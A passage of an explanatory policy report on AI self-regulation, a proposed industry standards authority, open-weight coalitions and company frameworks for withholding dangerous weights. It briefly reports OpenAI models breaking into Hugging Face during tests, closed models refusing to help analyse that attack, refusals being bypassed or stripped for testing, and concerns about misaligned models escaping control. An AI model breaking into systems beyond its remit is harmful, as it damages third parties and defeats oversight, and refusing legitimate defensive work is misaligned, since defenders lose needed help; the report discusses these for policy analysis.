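The third job could be useful because a promise to "test for dangerous abilities" leaves a company free to choose an easy test and run it once. A standard could specify which abilities to test, how hard testers must try to elicit them, and whether they get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

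The working group's list of possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. The group had not yet formally approached some of the people on the list, so the list mainly indicates the kind of person the companies want.

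### Who does the testing

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government already has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models, and they want to add further tests to those it runs. 李 reports that the division of labour is unsettled and that the two bodies might duplicate each other's work.

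If SAFA only writes standards, its standards will depend on a government office that SAFA's own members consider too small. If it also runs tests, a developer might pass SAFA's tests and fail the government's, and nobody has said which result would count. A private body would also struggle to test some subjects. For example, an examiner may need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct. A sensible split would leave those subjects to CAISI and the National Laboratories, and give SAFA the tests that need a lot of staff and computing power but no security clearance.

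The group had also not decided who could join. Meta and many developers of open models were expected to fall outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. If they were left out, the first round would consist largely of closed models, which developers can still fix or withdraw after release.

### Where the plan stood in December 2026

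As of early December 2026, no company or major news outlet appears to have announced a launch. The latest confirmed target, from September, is the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The government has meanwhile taken up some of the same work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that a new White House task force had told AI laboratories to report incidents. On 3 December, companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the accord, so they will probably choose their first auditors before SAFA can say who is qualified.

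Congress could change SAFA's role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, rely on independent organisations to check the models, so a private body that trained or certified those organisations would still be useful. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, which would leave much less for SAFA to do. But most of that bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a private body could fill the gap until then.

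### An open-weight model under review

A review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot fix every copy once the weights are public. How many problems the review would find depends on details that Hassabis's essay does not specify.

A company that wants to publish a new model's weights first has to find out whether the model reaches the frontier threshold, which the standards body would update as models improve. If the threshold rises with every advance by the leading developers, an open model a year behind them will be exempt, even if it has the same hacking skills that caused alarm the year before. A fixed threshold avoids this but would cover more and more small developers as training gets cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum's work on risk thresholds involves much the same choice between fixed and moving baselines.

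If the model qualifies, the examiners have up to 30 days to examine it. They could well find that it gives useful help with a dangerous virus, or that oddly phrased requests get past its refusals. The company could then retrain the model, or filter the training data and train a new version from scratch, before anyone outside the company had the weights.

Testing a model as its developer built it reveals little about what someone could turn it into. An examiner would have to remove the model's refusals and train it further on dangerous material, as OpenAI did before it released its gpt-oss models. Hassabis doesn't mention this kind of test. A month is probably long enough to run it, since removing refusals takes little time, but it is a short time for discovering uses nobody has thought of. OpenAI took nine months over the staged release of GPT-2, a far weaker model.

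If the model fails during the voluntary stage, the company can publish it anyway. In the mandatory stage, the company could not deploy it in the United States, and American cloud companies and most businesses would presumably avoid it. A foreign developer could still host the file abroad, where people in the United States could download it. This is a realistic case, since strong open-weight models already come from abroad. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) covers both Hassabis's proposal and Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot that now ranks among the leading open-weight models. A ban would keep such a model out of American products but would do little to stop criminals from getting it.

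The review also gives the body little control over a model after publication. Hassabis wants developers to work with the body on serious flaws found later, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't make anyone install a fix. By then, other people might have fine-tuned the model into hundreds of variants, some more dangerous than the version that passed. It is unclear whether each variant would need its own review, or who would submit it.

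### Whether the industry can examine itself

Critics of self-regulation doubt that companies will pay for an examiner that is willing to fail them. If SAFA held up a member's product for a month, the member could stop paying and leave, and with so few members, losing one would be serious. A FINRA member can't quit and stay in business. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves.

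Hassabis doesn't answer this objection in his essay. He expects industry to provide most of the money so that the body can hire top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. But his plan would give the body some independence by putting outside experts on its board and using tests that developers never see. The secret tests would help a good deal, since companies can't easily prepare for them. Independent experts may be harder to find, because many of the people who know enough have ties to the developers or to the government. Christiano, for example, advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Requiring members to commit to several years of fees would weaken their threat to leave. The Frontier Model Forum already asks its members for a three-year commitment.

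Nobody has said what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the White House accord by arguing that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish companies that fail to keep public promises. The same reasoning might apply to a company that publicly promised to follow SAFA's standards. But this would give companies a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely. The FTC would also usually act after the failure, and that delay would be a problem for hosted models and a worse one for published weights, which can't be recalled.

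According to Li, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a more basic doubt, that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry, whether or not it solves the problem. The Forum's record partly supports this, since after three years it still cannot make members follow its guidance.

### Barriers to entry

Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would make it harder for new competitors, especially open-model developers, to influence the standards they may later have to meet. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the large laboratories, makes a similar complaint about the White House accord. The leading companies already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees, so rules requiring them cost these companies little. An open-weight developer would have to build them from scratch, often with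 less revenue from the model to pay for them.

Hassabis would reply that small developers are exempt, and that any organisation can become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. The exemption protects a start-up while it is well behind the leaders, but ends just as it becomes a serious competitor. The start-up then has to pass tests that its rivals helped to design.

The threshold in Anthropic's June framework, the basis for its draft bill, could exempt small companies for longer than Hassabis's would. It covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But a company that gives its weights away might earn very little, so this rule could exempt a small open-weight developer whose model was as dangerous as a closed one. Hassabis's threshold looks better for safety because it depends on what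 the model can do. The burden on small developers would be easier to defend if the body tested their models for free and gave open-source representatives a vote on the benchmarks.

### The antitrust dispute

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a private standards body consists mostly of such agreements. Agreeing on how to test for biological risks is fairly safe legally, since companies in many industries write technical standards together. Agreeing on when to release products or how fast to develop them is much riskier. Hassabis's emergency slowdown and Amodei's coordination on pace would both have competitors jointly hold back production, which can be illegal even if their motives are good.

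Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which enforces antitrust law. AI Central reports that he has publicly described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy for locking out competitors through the cost of compliance. He therefore seems unlikely to welcome an antitrust exemption for the companies. His suspicion also complicates the Cato Institute's argument, which relies on the FTC to give voluntary promises some force.

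Federal oversight would reduce the antitrust risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. SAFA would have no such agency above it, but it could still set testing standards and certify auditors with modest legal risk, as long as each company decided for itself when to release a model. To coordinate a slowdown, the companies would probably need Congress to grant an exemption or put SAFA under a federal agency, which would return the plan to something close to what Hassabis proposed in July.

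## The coalitions for open weights

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, an organisation of companies and universities that favour open models, in December 2023. This was less than five months after the founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it, and long before anyone proposed a standards authority. An open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" and the Open Secure AI Alliance followed in July 2026, when the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models.

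### The AI Alliance

The AI Alliance began with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, who were much more varied than the Forum's members. They included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN, the Cleveland Clinic and nearly 20 universities. Most could not have joined the Forum because they could not train a frontier model.

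The founders set out six areas of work. For safety, they planned benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted tools for any developer. They also wanted to develop open models for science and for many languages, improve the software that lets AI run on different chips, support students and researchers, and hold events to promote open development. The sixth was to inform the public and policymakers, including about "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules aimed at particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

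Such a catalogue would be useful to a developer who wants to test a model before publishing it, but the launch plan didn't require anyone to run the tests or require members to publish their models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the shared tools would help everyone "whether models are shared openly or not".

The AI Alliance now consists of two linked American non-profits, each with its own board. One is a charity that coordinates research. The other is a business association whose goals include policy, advocacy and industry standards, according to TechIntelPro's *AI Alliance establishes non profit entities for open source AI growth*. The split makes legal sense because a US charity can take tax-deductible gifts but can do only limited lobbying, while a business association can lobby much more freely.

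It is unclear how active Meta still is. When the AI Alliance created the association, it gave the two founding co-chair positions to IBM's Anthony Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative. In August 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed Annunziata as chairman of the charity, so IBM at least remains closely involved. Meta still argues for openness under its own name.

The Alliance's purpose has become more commercial since 2023. Its leadership page now describes a community that helps businesses put AI agents to work in particular industries. The Alliance is also campaigning to build a fully open-source "sovereign AI foundation", for which it hopes to raise more than $100 million and attract 500 organisations and 10,000 contributors. Even if it meets these targets, the money would probably not pay for a frontier model. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want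 the US to support open-weight AI* says training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars. The supply of powerful open models therefore depends on what individual companies choose to publish.

### Washington's worry about Chinese models

In July 2026 the most impressive of those companies was Moonshot AI, a Chinese firm that had just released Kimi K3, a free-to-download model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Officials feared a crippling cyberattack and the loss of America's technical lead.

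Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property, and that it could impose sanctions if they were. His remarks appear in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a CNBC report reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. AI Central's *Cui Bono* adds that the White House accused a Chinese start-up of taking abilities from an American laboratory, and that a sanctions bill was advancing in Congress.

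The administration was divided, however. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that the White House adviser David Sacks had publicly championed open weights. In *AI #179 Part 2*, part of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had met several laboratories to discuss how American open models could catch up with China's. He points out that the government could keep Chinese models out, help to build better American ones, or do both.

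Start-ups were the first to object as a group. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to Lutnick and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, arguing that cutting off foreign models would weaken American start-ups and leave the AI giants with a monopoly. The association wrote on behalf of 179 start-ups, according to AI Central, or more than 200, according to the Indian Express.

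### The letter of 24 July

Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared in his first post on X. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes the letter as an apparent response to the government's concern about Chinese open-weight models, although the letter does not mention China.

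The signatories begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories hope AI will develop in a similar way. They think American leadership depends far more on how widely AI spreads through factories, hospitals and farms than on who owns the best model.

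The coalitions acknowledge the main risk of open weights, which is that a developer loses control of them after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The letter asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. This wording allows for later restrictions, but the signatories don't explain when one would be timely, except to say that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

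The signatories ask the government not to confuse distillation, a common technique, with theft. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them instead of broad limits on distillation.

They don't say what makes such an effort unlawful, which is the difficult part. If a company opened thousands of accounts, collected millions of answers from a closed model and trained a competitor on them, against the provider's terms, lawyers could argue for years over whether it broke a law or only a contract. The vague wording probably made the letter easier for OpenAI and Google to sign, since they had announced plans in April to share information about Chinese copying through the Frontier Model Forum. Huang's view is more relaxed than the one in the letter. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes,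 he compared distillation to the way people constantly learn from one another.

### From 25 signatories to more than 270

Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the 25 original names. Besides the large technology companies, they include investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, model developers such as Mistral and Arcee AI, and non-profits such as Mozilla. On launch day, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing and suggested that they would gain most from a crackdown.

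This was out of date within days for two of the three. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories by 25 July, including OpenAI, and Axios reported that Google joined that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 on 2 August. The official list, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 names on 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Microsoft is no longer adding signatories, according to its *Contact us* page for the letter.

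Anthropic is not on the list. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that he opposed a ban on open-weight models but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, all except Anthropic, therefore signed. This makes disagreement among the members a somewhat weaker explanation for the Forum's silence on open weights than it seemed from the launch list. But the letter is general enough that companies with very different practices could sign it. OpenAI and Google still sell their best models only as closed products, which is consistent with the letter. A technical standard would have to specify which models a developer should hold back, and the five might well disagree about that.

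Mowshowitz goes a little too far in concluding from these two signatures that the letter has no content. He reasons that the companies gave up nothing by signing, but the letter opposes a policy the government was considering at the time, and a company that signed it would look foolish lobbying for that policy later. Still, a signature is very weak evidence of how a company will release its own models.

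### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, three days after the letter. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) described the launch in the context of the debate in Washington over whether and how to restrict open models. The first members were Nvidia, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines Lab and more than 25 other companies. By late October, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* listed about 120 partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank Capital One and foreign firms such as Samsung Electronics and Thales.

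OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not among them. Meta's absence is the most surprising, since the company co-founded the AI Alliance and signed the letter on the first day.

The new alliance has a narrower purpose than the letter and concentrates on computer security. Its members plan to use open tools to find, disclose and repair software flaws, building on projects at the Linux Foundation. They also want to make AI agents safer to run. An agent consists of a model, guardrails and a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Nvidia argues that safety depends on this whole system, including permissions and logs, and not only on whether the weights are open.

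This is a reasonable point about agents that companies run themselves. A bank that uses an agent to repair its code can limit which files the agent may open and record every command, whether the model is open or closed. But a criminal who downloads the same model will build a harness without those limits.

Nvidia lists several contributions from members:

- Nvidia's own NOOA, a research framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit;
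- Hewlett Packard Enterprise's work on SPIFFE/SPIRE, which lets agents and other software prove their identity cryptographically;
- Hugging Face's Safetensors, a file format for weights that prevents hidden code from running when someone loads a model;
- IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, which supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software;
- Microsoft's MDASH, in which several AI agents search for bugs, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them;
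- SpaceXAI's Grok Build, an open-source coding agent.

SpaceXAI also plans to publish the weights of its Grok models. Each of these contributions comes from one or two companies, and the alliance as a whole appears to have built no tools since then, as of late October. The clearest change since the launch is that it has more partners.

Nvidia says "the world needs both closed and open models", and that defenders should be able to choose whichever suits the job. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July, when closed models refused to analyse the attack and the company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. GLM 5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Washington was considering banning this kind of model.

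### The case they share

The three efforts make much the same case for open weights, starting with access. Very few start-ups, universities or public bodies can afford to train an advanced model, but many can adapt an existing one. The July letter adds that most work doesn't require the best model. An insurer, for example, could sort thousands of routine claims with a small downloaded model and pay for a frontier model only when a claim is unusually complicated.

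Access to a closed model is less secure than access to a downloaded one, because the customer depends on decisions it can't influence. Anthropic's customers, for example, lost access to Fable 5 in June. A company that has downloaded a model also keeps any fine-tuning it has done.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights are the only way for people to truly own the AI they use. People use a closed model on terms that the company can change. He thinks this could decide how free people are if AI becomes central to the economy.

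Open weights also create competition in several markets. When many cloud companies can host the same model, they have to compete on price and service, and so do the makers of the chips it runs on. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, which signed the letter, told Forlini that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure", given how much companies now spend on AI. The signatories also see a political benefit, because open weights would make it harder for a few providers to control a technology that everyone relies on.

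Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. A researcher who has the weights can study a model's internal activity as it answers, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards fail. Few developers of closed models let the public do either. A closed model might therefore have a fault that only its developer could find, and the developer might prefer not to publicise it. Supporters of open weights can also point out that the models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its most capable models closed.

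The argument about China builds on the others. If businesses want capable models they can download and adapt, and American companies don't offer any, they will use Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models might stop businesses inside the United States from using them but would have little effect on a company in Jakarta or Nairobi. Sriram Krishnan, a possible leader of the planned Standards Authority, has said open-weight models are how the United States will win on AI.

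This last argument partly conflicts with the one about competition. The price pressure that Catasta welcomes comes from Chinese models, while supporters of American leadership want American models to replace them. Both groups could sign the letter because it doesn't mention China.

### Promises and requests

The coalitions make quite specific requests of the government. On safety, they mostly offer tools and research, and they place few obligations on their members.

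| Effort | What it offers on safety | What it asks of government |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted tools | Priority for open-source AI, and rules aimed at particular uses |
| July 2026 letter | A general case that openness helps safety, with no undertakings by the signatories | Computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, no premature restrictions, and targeted action against unlawful copying |
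| Open Secure AI Alliance | Open tools for finding flaws and controlling agents | Treatment of open models as defensive assets, no blanket restrictions, and investment in datasets, attack simulators and testing tools |

The Open Secure AI Alliance comes closest to describing a duty for developers. Nvidia says developers should combine openness with strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation, quick fixes for flaws and clear rules against malicious use. But it doesn't say who would write the rules, how strong the safeguards must be, or what a partner should do if a model fails its evaluation.

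None of the three founding texts requires members to test a model before publishing its weights, or specifies capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to publish. Some members have accepted such duties elsewhere, as Microsoft has in its safety framework, but a start-up that has only signed the July letter has not.

A coalition of chipmakers, banks and universities would find it hard to set such duties because most of its members don't train frontier models. Its developers could still adopt a minimum test for open releases, which would make their requests to government more convincing.

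### Models at the frontier

Mowshowitz objects that the signatories defend open weights in general and never address the most capable models. He accepts that it is reasonable to support open release up to some level of capability. Above that level, he argues, an open-weight model is unsafe, and safeguards cannot make it safe because anyone can remove them.

He expects open models to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within about a year, and he considers it impossible for developers to make such a model safe to publish. He predicts that the world will repair some vulnerable software in time but still suffer some damage from attacks, and will then face the same problem with the next generation of models.

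Mowshowitz also thinks the comparison with open-source software is misleading. A programmer can find a faulty line in source code, correct it and send the correction to everyone, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. He mentions Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that developers let researchers study a model's internals without putting the weights online. This would provide much of the scrutiny the signatories want, but the developer could choose which researchers get access, and the weights might still leak.

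Much of the economic case holds despite this objection, because the insurer with routine claims and most universities can use a model that is a year or two behind the frontier. Two other arguments require open weights at or near the frontier, where the danger is greatest. One is the argument for defenders, who the signatories say need abilities comparable to the attackers'. The other is the argument about the power of a few companies, since a weak open model does little to restrain the owner of a much stronger closed one.

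The letter's preference for protections that respond to demonstrated harms is hard to defend for such models, because thousands of people may already have copies by the time the harm occurs.

The signatories' best reply is that attackers will get powerful AI anyway. Nvidia argues that closing a model's weights doesn't stop determined attackers from seeking or exploiting powerful AI. They can trick a closed model, steal its weights or download a foreign model. If the US government banned open models, hospitals and banks would comply but criminals wouldn't, so defenders would have weaker tools than attackers.

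This is a strong argument against banning models that are already available, but a much weaker one for publishing a model more dangerous than anything people can download today. The first developer to release such a model can't say that attackers already had an equivalent, unless attackers could get the same help from a closed model.

Alexander's position helps the supporters of open weights because he would rather wait than spend political effort on a ban now. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives closed developers time to warn people and prepare defences. He also expects governments to act quickly after the first serious attack.

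His argument is about tactics, and he doesn't share the signatories' confidence. He thinks open weights probably can't last, and says he would be shocked if defenders avoided even a small disaster. He admits that biological attacks are a hard case for his approach. They are so rare that AI could go from slightly helpful to enormously helpful before anyone attempted one, so governments would get no early warning.

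## The case for withholding the most capable weights

The case for keeping some models' weights closed rests on four premises:

- a developer can't take weights back after publishing them;
- anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards;
- nobody can monitor what the holders do with their copies;
- some abilities would let a small group of people cause very large harm.

Both sides mostly accept the first three. The signatories of the July 2026 letter concede that a developer loses control of released weights, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that release "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Mowshowitz points out that the bill covers only hosted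 models, since an open-weight model can't have a kill switch.

The fourth premise is a prediction about what particular models can do, so it needs more support. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes scenarios in which such harm might happen, including one where a small group with little or moderate skill uses a model to carry out complex chemical or biological work that the group could not otherwise have done. Meta says these outcomes do not necessarily reflect what its models can do today.

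### A ban or a limit

The first three premises are true of every open-weight model, even a small one that can only translate restaurant menus. They explain why a mistake would be permanent, but only the fourth premise gives a reason to expect a disaster. The argument therefore supports withholding only models that have very dangerous abilities.

A ban on all open weights would need a further premise, such as that nobody can tell dangerous models from harmless ones. That premise has some merit, because people often find ways to make a model more capable after its release. Google DeepMind lists such improvements among the things its risk assessments could consider. This is a reason to set the limit some way below the dangerous level, but it doesn't justify withholding a model that is years behind the frontier and that thousands of people have already studied.

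A developer can release withheld weights later, but it can't recall them once they are published. So a developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is has a reason to wait, even if it thinks the model is probably safe. In the meantime, hospitals, researchers and start-ups go without the model. The reason to wait weakens as test results come in and as defenders repair the software that the model could have attacked or build other defences against it.

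Withholding weights does much less to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control than to prevent misuse. Meta expects chemical, biological and cyber catastrophes to come mainly from people misusing a model, but thinks loss of control could be about as likely with any type of deployment, including internal use. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests, so keeping their weights closed did not prevent the attack.

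### Anthropic's position

Anthropic is the developer most closely associated with this argument, and people have accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July that the company had never advocated such a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this danger, because the worst case may be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

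His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be seriously misaligned, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Here he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones, for the reasons in the first three premises. He still opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers.

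He also proposes that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against industrial-scale distillation. He would require all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to go through safety testing before release.

In the post, Amodei accepts the July letter's claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. But he rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions.

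This is a coherent reason not to sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported it as a reply to people who accused Anthropic of protecting its business. It doesn't fully remove that suspicion, because a testing rule that applies equally to open and closed models would still be much harder for open models to pass. The developer of a hosted model with dangerous abilities could pass by adding filters and monitoring, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to show that the model was safe without them. Above some level of ability, the rule could therefore amount to a ban on open weights.

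Amodei says that testing should establish whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training. If such methods let developers confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model and remove it before publication, capable open models might pass the tests.

### Google's position

Google signed the letter. According to Webull, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that he was "very happy to support this on behalf of Google" and pointed to the company's Gemma models, which people have downloaded more than 300 million times. Demis Hassabis also endorsed the letter, but Webull reported that he added the condition that responsible standards should guide the deployment of both open and proprietary systems.

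In an interview reported in *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* (Eadicicco and Stewart, 2025), Hassabis asked how to keep powerful systems from bad actors while letting good ones use them. *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* (Cybernews, October 2026) quoted him suggesting that defenders might use new systems before general release.

Google and Anthropic therefore disagree less than one would expect from the list of signatories. Both want tests for the most capable models, whether open or closed, and both would exempt weaker ones. They differ most clearly in what they release. Google publishes the weights of some of its smaller models, while Anthropic sells access to Claude and does not release its weights.

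### What the company frameworks allow

Under a conditional position based on testing before release, a developer may publish a model's weights if tests show that the model stays below a threshold of dangerous ability even after hostile fine-tuning. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, at least until defences improve.

OpenAI followed roughly this procedure with gpt-oss-120b. It published the weights after concluding that its attack-style training had not brought the model to the "High" level in biology, chemistry or hacking. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it explained that an internal safety group reviews separate reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy it. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI also rejected "unrestricted release" of frontier hacking abilities, but it equally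 opposed confining them to a few selected organisations.

These rules may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework after the Hugging Face attack and signs that its Astra model might reach the highest level of hacking ability.

Google DeepMind's framework is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Even if a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, Google can release it under two conditions. Safeguards must have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and either the company must have protected the weights well enough against theft or "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

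Google can waive the protection of the weights if it decides that publishing them is worth it, but it still has to meet the first condition. That should be difficult, because several of the safeguards it lists, such as monitoring, checking users' identity and closing accounts, work only if the model is hosted. However, Google may also consider what other public models can do. If they are about as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. The framework could therefore allow Google to publish a model with dangerous abilities once another company has released a similar one.

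Google applies the same weighing of benefits to models that speed up AI research. At the highest level of this capability, a model could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at a similar cost. Google recommends exceptional security for such a model and says unrestricted access to it could be catastrophic, yet the clause on open release still covers it. It is hard to imagine the benefits of releasing it outweighing the risks, so Google could presumably have excluded it from the clause without losing much.

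Meta treats open release as one of several ways to deploy a model and applies the same thresholds to all of them. It first tests a version without safeguards and rates the risk as "critical", "high" or "moderate or lower". Meta can deploy a model with either of the top two ratings only after safeguards have reduced its risk to "moderate or lower". Meta says it will share weights when this is "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework". If it later moves a model "from a closed deployment to an open release", it will update the model's published risk report.

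That provision could matter soon. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported in August that Meta had released a new open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Any filters or account controls that helped the hosted version earn a low rating would not be evidence for the downloadable version, so an honest update would have to be based on the model without them.

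All three companies thus allow open release under conditions. Meta's rule is the easiest to state, while Google's leaves the most to judgment.

### The Partnership on AI's guidance

The Partnership on AI, a broad forum that technology companies founded in 2016 and non-profits later joined, gave similar advice before any of these three companies had published a framework. It presented its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in London in 2023 and invited public comment. Developers choose one of three capability levels, from specialised to frontier models, and one of four release types: open access, hosted access, research release, or no release outside the company. The guidance then lists practices for that combination.

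Under the Partnership's guidance, the developer of a narrow model can publish it openly with fairly light precautions. For a frontier model, the Partnership advises starting with restricted access and a staged release, and considering open weights only after gaining confidence that the risks are manageable. But the frontier category covers models well beyond the current state of the art, so a model could drop out of it as others caught up, even if it was still dangerous.

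A steering committee on safety-critical AI shaped the guidance, with contributions from the Partnership's wider membership. That membership is far more varied than the Frontier Model Forum's, and by 2024 it had reached 126 organisations in 16 countries. At the end of 2025 the board included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, and from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and two universities. But a broad membership doesn't guarantee outsiders much influence. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying that civil society had a shrinking role and had not changed the companies' attitudes.

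In 2024 the Partnership held a workshop with GitHub specifically on open models. The resulting advice covers the original developer and also the people who fine-tune a model, host its weights or build products with it. This is sensible, since some of them can act on copies that the developer no longer controls. It isn't clear whether the Partnership has revised its 2023 guidance.

### Risk at the margin

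Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already get an equally useful one. Anthropic made this argument in June, when export controls led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It complained that the restricted ability was widely available elsewhere, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's argument resembled the July letter, whose signatories also warn that restrictions mainly affect people who obey them.

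GPT-5.5 runs on servers whose operators can block requests and close accounts. Its existence was therefore a good argument for letting Anthropic sell a similar hosted model, but a poor one for publishing weights that anyone could retrain in private. The fair comparison for a new open-weight model is with what an attacker could already get from existing open weights and from closed models with their safeguards in place.

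The marginal test compares a model with those already available for download, so it mostly helps to decide which models to withhold. A model that only matched older ones would pass, while one that made a new kind of attack possible would fail. How many models would pass depends on how much danger open weights are found to add.

Companies could still use the test to excuse their own releases by citing one another's. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't rise. Google's allowance for other public models has no such condition. Allowances like these could lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

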